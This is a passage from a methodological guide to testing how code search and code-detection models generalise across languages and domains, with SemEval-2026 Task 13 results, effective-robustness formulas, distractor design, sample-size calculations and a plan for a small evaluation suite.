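$$D=\frac{(A_{01}-A_{00})+(A_{11}-A_{10})}{2}=\frac{-20-35}{2}=-27.5.$$

The interaction measures how much the effect of one change depends on the other:

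$$I=A_{11}-A_{10}-A_{01}+A_{00}=35-70-60+80=-15.$$

The model scores 35% on Ruby web applications. If the two effects added up, it would lose 10 points for Ruby and 20 for web applications, and would score 50%. Perhaps it can handle an unfamiliar library in familiar syntax, or unfamiliar syntax in a familiar kind of program, but not both at once.

The 80% and 35% scores alone would not be enough to tell how much of the 45-point drop came from the change of language. GenCodeSearchNet has this problem because all its statistical code is in R.

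#### Filling the four cells

Both cells for new languages must contain the same languages in the same proportions, and both cells for new domains must contain the same mix of domains. If the contest problems were in Ruby and the web applications mostly in PHP, comparing the two domains would also compare Ruby with PHP.

Some combinations of domain and language are rare. Operating-system kernels, for example, are mostly written in C and rarely in Ruby. Designers can translate programs to fill a gap, but the translations may not look like code a Ruby programmer would write. Choosing domains that already have programs in every tested language avoids this problem but limits what the suite can cover.

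The four scores also reflect differences in difficulty between the cells. As in a split by date, these can be measured by training a second model on an equally large mixture of all four cells. Suppose the second model scores 80% on Python contest problems, 76% on Ruby contest problems, 66% on Python web applications and 60% on Ruby web applications. The first model's scores are then 0, 6, 6 and 25 points lower. Applying the formulas to these gaps gives −12.5 for both language and domain, and −13 for the interaction. Domain had seemed to matter more than language only because web applications were harder.

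### Machine-written code across languages and domains

Task 13 of the 2026 SemEval, a yearly series of public competitions in language processing, uses the two-by-two design. The organisers' page, *SemEval-2026 Task 13* from MBZUAI (an AI university in Abu Dhabi), describes the main subtask as deciding whether a person or a language model wrote a piece of code. The training data contain 500,000 contest-style programs in C++, Python and Java. The test covers all four combinations of familiar or new language with familiar or new domain. The new languages are Go, PHP, C#, C and JavaScript, and the new domains are research code and production code.

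The leaderboard shows only one score for the four cells together. Entrants couldn't calculate separate scores because the organisers released the main test set without labels or language information (Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken, 2026, *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13*). Scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for human-written and machine-written code.

| Model fine-tuned by Berdichevsky and colleagues | Validation, familiar language and domain | Test, all four cells |
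|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.996 | 0.789 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.994 | 0.760 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.991 | 0.450 |

The validation scores differ by 0.005, but the test scores differ by 0.339. These are the team's best runs; its official entry scored 0.730. The organisers' baseline, a fine-tuned CodeBERT, scored 0.305, well below the roughly 0.5 expected from guessing.

A model with a low score may still produce probabilities that help distinguish machine-written code from human-written code. Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026), in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, fine-tuned Gemma-3-27B, which scored 0.480 with the usual probability threshold of 50%. The score rose to 0.698 when they labelled a program as machine-written only if the model gave that label a probability of 100%. At the 50% threshold, the model had labelled far too much unfamiliar code as machine-written.

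Chauhan and Nur (2026) report a higher score of 0.845 in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, but it is hard to rely on. Their separate results for human and machine code imply an accuracy of about 85%, not the 89.2% they state. Their figures may also come from a small labelled sample of the test data instead of the full set.

#### Language or domain as the cause

In *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026) report that classifiers using the vectors of three pretrained code models scored between 0.95 and 0.98 on validation data, but only 0.25 to 0.49 on a sample of 1,000 test programs. They attribute the drop to the new languages. They note that over 91% of the training programs are in Python, where indentation is part of the syntax, so a cue based on indentation may not work in other languages.

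That can't be settled with a combined score, but a related benchmark, *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026), reports the cells separately. It uses the same design with similar data, and its team includes organisers of the SemEval task. The table gives the macro F1, averaged over the benchmark's detectors.

| | Contest-style code | Research and production code |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar languages | 0.63 | 0.20 |
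| New languages | 0.42 | 0.21 |

The average effect is −0.10 for language and −0.32 for domain, which supports Orel and colleagues' conclusion that domain shift is the main cause of errors. Skurla and colleagues also found some evidence against language as the main cause. On a substitute test set, their detector did relatively well on C and C#, although neither was in its training data.

The interaction is +0.22, which seems to say that a new language does less harm when the domain is new too. A more likely explanation is that the scores in the new domains had almost no room left to fall. If a share $p$ of the programs is machine-written, a detector that calls everything machine-written has a precision of $p$ and a recall of 1 for that class, and an F1 of 0 for the human class. Its macro F1 is therefore

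$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2p}{1+p}+0\right)=\frac{p}{1+p}.$$

Six of the nine classical detectors in *AICD Bench* scored exactly 0.1802 on the whole test, which is what they would get by labelling every program machine-written if 22% of the programs were. The benchmark's random and majority baselines, 0.4573 and 0.4383, imply the same share. The six can't have labelled everything human-written, because Orel and colleagues found human-written programs that every detector got wrong.

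If the share of machine-written code is similar in the new domains, scores of 0.20 and 0.21 mean that most detectors labelled nearly everything machine-written, so adding a new language could hardly lower the scores further. This share also affects the scores directly. In a balanced test, a detector that labels everything machine-written would score 0.33 instead of 0.18. Part of the measured domain effect could therefore come from a different balance of classes, and reporting the share for each cell would show how much.

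#### Cues that change their meaning

Orel and colleagues suggest that the detectors failed because coding style differs between domains. Contest solutions usually have few comments, while research code often has many. A detector trained on contest code can learn to treat long comments as a sign that a language model wrote the code, and so wrongly flag well-documented research code. The detectors also relied heavily on features typical of contest programs, such as the line `class Solution`.

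The domain shift in detecting machine-written code differs from the one in code search. Whether a description fits a function doesn't depend on where the function came from, but the same well-commented function may be more likely to be machine-written on a contest site than in a research project. If so, both the inputs and the probability of each answer change between domains, which is a full shift. A detector that sees only the code then can't give the right probability for such functions in both domains.

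Training on contest code isn't necessarily harmful, though. Fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-72B's score on the SemEval test from 0.449 to 0.789 and Qwen3-32B's from 0.508 to 0.760, but Qwen3-8B's only from 0.436 to 0.450. Berdichevsky and colleagues made only one pass through the data, at a low learning rate, with equal numbers of examples for each language and class. Training for longer or at a higher learning rate improved the validation score but lowered the test score. Developers who stop training when the validation score peaks may therefore get a detector that works worse on unfamiliar code.

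## Scoring the suite and sizing its test sets

Each model gets a score on every test set in the suite. A raw score on shifted data doesn't measure generalisation, because it also depends on how good the model is in general and how hard the test is. A model with an MRR of 0.70 on Ruby may do just as well on Python, or much better.

### Four reference points

A score on shifted data should be reported with at least four others: the chance level, the model's own in-distribution score, the score of a model trained on the target data, and the score of a simple method such as keyword search. In this invented example, two models trained on Python code search rank 100 candidates for each query, and the figures are mean reciprocal ranks (MRRs).

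| | Python | Ruby | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ordering | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Keyword search | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Model B | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Model B, fine-tuned on Ruby instead | – | 0.78 | – |

Model B is the better choice for searching Ruby code, even though Model A has the smaller drop. Model A barely beat keyword search on Python, so it had little advantage to lose. Fine-tuning Model B on Ruby search data raises its Ruby score by 0.08 to 0.78, so that much of its drop comes from the lack of such data. The other 0.12 remains, perhaps because the Ruby test is harder.

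The same thing happens with real models. When Hu and colleagues tested two small networks on new authors in Python800, the weaker one, which ignores word order, fell from 67.3% to 63.4%. The convolutional network lost more than twice as much, falling from 77.2% to 66.9%, but still scored higher.

Chance accuracy matters most when a test has few possible answers. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One model with 30 billion parameters scored 96.1% in-distribution, 86.0% on one shifted test and 49.7% on another. Guessing gives 50%, so the model did no better than chance on the last test.

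### Effective robustness

Better models tend to do better on every test, so a high score on shifted data may reflect only a high in-distribution score. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues introduced effective robustness in their 2020 study of image classifiers. They fitted a line to the scores of 78 standard models and used it to predict a model's shifted accuracy from its in-distribution accuracy $x$:

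$$\beta(x)=\operatorname{logit}^{-1}\big(w\operatorname{logit}(x)+b\big),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

Effective robustness is the amount by which a model $f$ beats that prediction:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)\big).$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. It stretches the scale near 100%, where a gain of one point can halve the number of errors.

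Taori and colleagues give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. Suppose the line for standard models shows that the shift multiplies the odds of a right answer by 0.6. For the first model, odds of 4 to 1 become 2.4 to 1, a predicted accuracy of 70.6%, and its actual accuracy is 4.4 points higher. For the second model, odds of 9 to 1 become 5.4 to 1, a predicted accuracy of 84.4%. Its actual accuracy is 8.4 points lower, so it has lower effective robustness than the first model despite its higher shifted score.

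On a newly collected version of the standard image test, the line fitted almost perfectly ($r^2$ = 1.00). Few robustness techniques raised models above it. The main exceptions were some models trained on far more data, and the best of these gained only about 2 points.

Effective robustness can also be higher for a model that is less accurate on the shifted test. Training classifiers to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to images put them an average of 6.7 points above the line on a test with video frames, but lowered their accuracy on that test by an average of 8.5 points compared with the same models without it. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting this change in shifted accuracy, which they call relative robustness.

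### Whether the line holds for code

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found a similar relation for satellite and wildlife photographs, but a weaker one for tissue samples and some artificial corruptions. In language tasks, *GLUE-X* (2022) found a linear relation overall, but almost none for two of its data sets. The slope can also be negative. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found, in an experiment with coloured digits, that models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse on shifted data when many training labels were wrong and colour was a misleading cue. This is a concern for code search, where outdated comments act as wrong labels.

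Researchers have tested the relation for code mainly on short programming problems. *Dynamic Benchmarking of Reasoning Capabilities in Code Large Language Models* (2025) rewrote HumanEval and MBPP problems with new scenarios but the same algorithms. For about a dozen public models, scores on the original and rewritten problems lay close to a line. Models deliberately trained on the original test problems fell well off the line, as did Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, for which the paper reports suspected contamination.

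However, LiveCodeBench plotted models' scores on an extended HumanEval against their scores on its own easy problems and found two separate clusters, neither of which a single line would describe well. One small model scored 59.8% on the extended HumanEval and 26.3% on the easy LiveCodeBench problems. Many of the models in the weaker cluster were fine-tuned versions of open models and may have overfitted to HumanEval.

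None of this establishes a linear relationship for transfer between programming languages or domains. The CodeS results can't do so either, because they cover only five models. On the token split of Python800, the two small networks score below 80% in-distribution and the three pretrained models score above 96%, so a line would fit these two clusters well whatever the underlying relationship.

A further problem is that models trained on different data have no common in-distribution test. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared image models trained on two collections. The models looked more robust when the in-distribution test came from the collection they had not been trained on. Using both tests to predict out-of-distribution accuracy removed most of this contradiction. In a similar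 comparison, the apparent advantage of one group of models fell from 3.9 points to 0.6.

A code suite can therefore report effective robustness for models fine-tuned on the same data, if there are enough models to fit a line. Shi, Carlini and colleagues produced extra models with little compute by training on different fractions of the data, which would also work for small code encoders. For large models with secret training data, the four reference points are safer.

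### Combining scores

Each kind of shift should have its own score. In the 2026 study by Shi and colleagues, the syntax shift lowered accuracy on one classification data set and raised it on another, which an average would hide. The choice of metric can also reverse the direction of a small effect. On new authors in Python800, RoBERTa's accuracy rose by 0.9 points while its macro F1 fell by 0.9.

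Boglioni and colleagues checked whether success on one shifted test predicts success on another. They tested each model repeatedly during fine-tuning, removed the part of each shifted score that the in-distribution score predicted, and correlated the remainders between tests. The same two tests could correlate positively for one model and negatively for another, with no clear trend by model size. All their tests used one natural-language task, so the pattern may differ for code, but a suite's designers can't assume that results on one shifted test will predict results on the others.

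If users need a single score, the designers should publish the weight of every data set in it. The weights should match expected use, so a company with mostly Ruby code would give Ruby most of the weight. Each shifted data set should count towards only one of the scores being combined. In GenCodeSearchNet, StatCodeSearch counts towards several and so has half the combined weight.

The suite should report the worst group's score alongside the average. Koh and colleagues score their satellite task by the worst region. For product reviews, they use the 10th percentile of accuracy across users, which suits a test with many small groups. A code suite could use the score of the worst language or the 10th-percentile project.

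When groups are small, the lowest measured score tends to understate the model's true worst-group accuracy. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% in each of five languages, and each measured score has a standard error (its typical chance deviation) of 3 points. On average, the lowest of the five scores will be about 66.5%.

A single shifted test can also contain groups that behave in opposite ways. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds or thousands of models for each of several data sets. Models with higher in-distribution accuracy did better on a full set of chest X-rays from a new source (correlation 0.86), but worse on a subset of about 77% of the images (correlation −0.60). The researchers found this subset with an algorithm that searched for the most negative correlation,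 though they confirmed the result on models that the search hadn't used. In another data set, they found only a small subset of this kind. Breaking scores down by known properties, such as function length or library, is a simpler way to look for such groups in code.

### Distractors

The difficulty of a ranking test depends largely on the wrong candidates. Many researchers still draw them at random. *Large Language Models are Qualified Benchmark Builders* (2025), for example, uses the other 999 pieces of code in a batch of 1,000. The model in *Approaching Code Search for Python as a Translation Retrieval Problem* (2024) was almost perfect with a very small pool, but its MRR fell as the pool grew.

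*Launder-Bench* (2026), whose task is to trace a rewritten repository back to the original, varied both the number and the kind of distractors. The table shows how often UniXcoder, an encoder for text and code, ranked the original first.

| Candidates | Chance | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|
| 2, random distractor | 50% | 84% |
| 20, random distractors | 5% | 42% |
| 20, including distractors from the same domain | 5% | 22% |
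| all 1,382 | 0.07% | 7% |

The last score looks low but is almost 100 times chance. Changing the kind of distractor roughly halved the score even though the pool size stayed the same, so a drop of that size under shift could come entirely from a different choice of distractors.

A model can reject random distractors just by recognising the topic, so testing whether it notices details requires hard ones. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) takes hard distractors from failed solutions to the same programming problem, so the code attempts the right task but doesn't work. It gives correct solutions a relevance grade of 2 and these distractors a grade of 1, and scores rankings with nDCG, which accepts grades. Under the usual formula, a broken program near the top earns more credit than unrelated code would, although a user who needs working code would want both to count as zero.

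The same procedure must produce the distractors in every test set. If the Python distractors come from all kinds of software and the Ruby ones only from web applications, the Ruby test will be harder even for a model that transfers perfectly. People should also check a sample of the hard distractors, because some will be correct answers.

### Overlap and execution

The suite should test generated code by running it whenever possible, because overlap scores such as BLEU can rank wrong programs above right ones and also depend on the style of the reference answers.

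Scoring by execution requires tests that are equally strict throughout the suite. Designers can check this by translating the same set of deliberately broken programs into each language and comparing how many the tests catch.

Memorisation can raise a model's score even when its code is run against tests. *Dynamic Benchmarking of Reasoning Capabilities in Code Large Language Models* therefore proposes spreading a model's attempts over several reworded versions of a problem. Training a small Llama model on the test problems raised its ordinary pass@3 from 0.22 to 0.82, but its score on the reworded versions fell from 0.17 to 0.13.

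### How many functions a test needs

A difference of a few points between two test sets can easily arise by chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% on Python and 65% on Ruby, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power). They also accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. With separate, independent functions in each set, the number needed per set is

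$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.70\times 0.30+0.65\times 0.35\big]}{0.05^2}\approx 1{,}370.$$

Functions from one project aren't independent, because they share names, libraries and programmers. If each project supplies $m$ functions and the results within a project have a correlation of $\rho$ (here a correlation, not effective robustness), the required number grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

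With 20 functions per project and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, and each test set needs about 3,980 functions from roughly 200 projects. Taking only five functions from each project lowers the factor to 1.4 and the total to about 1,920, but requires about 385 projects. Adding more functions from the same projects soon stops helping, because at this correlation a project of any size is worth no more than ten independent functions.

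In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), this correction made the standard error three times as large for a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and nearly twice as large for a test with 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The same correction applies when researchers average over languages in a test that poses each programming problem in several languages, because the versions of one problem aren't independent.

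### Paired comparisons and resampling

When two models answer the same questions, researchers should compare them question by question. Suppose both models are right on 56% of the functions, only the first on 14%, only the second on 9%, and neither on 21%. Their accuracies are again 70% and 65%. Functions on which the models agree add nothing to the difference between them. About 710 independent functions are enough to detect this five-point difference.

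Pairing also works for a renaming test, where each function has an original and a renamed version, and for a parallel set of problems in two languages. It doesn't work for comparing old code with new code when the functions are different. Showing that one model generalises better than another is harder still, because it means comparing two drops. If the models disagree as often on the shifted set as in the example, detecting a 5-point difference between their drops takes about 1,430 independent functions in each set.

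Randomness in a model's answers adds further noise to its score. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one cuts the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

To calculate an interval that allows for shared projects, researchers can resample whole projects:

1. Draw as many projects as the test set contains, allowing repeats.
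2. Keep all the functions from each project drawn, with both models' results.
3. Recalculate the difference between the models.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies the same remedy to paraphrases by resampling whole questions. It also cites a finding that the standard errors reported in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. Software such as *evalci* (2026) handles paired and clustered comparisons using decades-old methods.

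A large test set doesn't reduce variation between training runs. In experiments by Boglioni and colleagues, one model's in-distribution accuracy varied by 1.3 points over three runs, but its accuracy on a shifted test varied by 13.3. Anyone evaluating a training method should therefore repeat the training several times.

### How many languages or domains

Adding test functions makes a score more precise for the languages in the test, but not for other languages. Suppose a model's accuracy drops by 4, 6, 10, 15 and 20 points in five new languages, an average of 11. If we treat the five as a random sample of languages, the 95% confidence interval for the average drop runs from about 3 to 19 points. The 95% prediction interval for one further language runs from a gain of about 9 points to a drop of about 31, which is too wide to be of much use.

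Even that is optimistic, because designers usually pick popular languages with plenty of public code. A suite with only one new language or domain can't show how much drops vary, and its results support claims about that language or domain alone.

### A plan for a small suite

A team wants to know whether a search model fine-tuned on Python web applications will also work for Ruby and for command-line tools. Programmers write both kinds of software in both languages, so the team can fill all four cells of a two-by-two design with natural code. A fifth cell tests whether the model relies on names.

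| Cell | Code | Change from the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| A | Python web applications, from held-out projects | none intended |
| B | the functions in A, with placeholder names | names |
| C | Ruby web applications | language |
| D | Python command-line tools | domain |
| E | Ruby command-line tools | language and domain |

Each natural cell contains 2,000 functions, five from each of 400 projects. The four cells hold 8,000 functions, plus the renamed copies, which is less than a tenth of the size of GenCodeSearchNet's test data. The team assumes a within-project correlation of 0.1 and first checks this in a small trial. At 80% power, the suite can detect drops of about 3.5 points from changing names, where each function is paired with its renamed copy, and about 5 points from changing language or domain. An interaction between language and domain would have to be about 7 points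 to be detected.

Every query has 100 candidates from its own cell. The team runs each test once with random distractors and once with some of them replaced by similar functions from the same project. It removes near-duplicates of the training code and, where it can, uses functions written after the pretrained model's release.

The controls are random ordering, keyword search in every cell, and a second model fine-tuned on an equal mixture of the four kinds of code. The team trains each of the two models three times, starting from the same pretrained model and using the same number of training functions.

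The main score is the share of queries for which the right function ranks first, and MRR is a supplementary score. The team reports the scores for all five cells and the drop from cell A to each of the other four, with intervals computed by resampling projects. It also names the worst cell but publishes no combined score. All four drops are relative to cell A, so a chance error in A's score shifts them together.

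The evaluation card has these entries.

| Test | Motivation | Generalisation type | Shift type | Shift source | Shift locus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | intrinsic | robustness | covariate | generated | fine-tune train–test |
| A to C | practical | across languages | covariate | naturally occurring | fine-tune train–test |
| A to D | practical | across domains | covariate | naturally occurring | fine-tune train–test |
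| A to E | practical | across languages and domains | covariate | naturally occurring | fine-tune train–test |

Beside the card, the team records whether the pretraining data contained Ruby, each cell's measured distance from the fine-tuning data, and the number of functions and projects.

### What the results would mean

| Pattern | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Scores near keyword search everywhere, with small drops | the model has learned little beyond matching words |
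| A large drop in B, but little in C or D | the model relies on names, which remain helpful in the new language and domain |
| A drop in C for the first model but not the mixed one | the fine-tuning data lack Ruby, and adding some should help |
| A similar drop in C for both models | the Ruby test is harder, or the pretrained model knows too little Ruby |
| A drop in D for the first model but not the mixed one | the fine-tuning data lack command-line tools |
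| A drop in E larger than those in C and D together | the model can handle either change alone better than both at once |
| Drops only with hard distractors | the model still finds the right topic but misses details |

A drop that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the model generalises. If the measured drop in C is 3 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 6.5, the true drop could be zero or large enough to matter. To claim that a model transfers well, the team should decide before testing how large a drop it would accept, such as 5 points, and check that the whole interval lies below that limit. A measured drop of 1 point, with an interval from −2.5 to 4.5, would pass.
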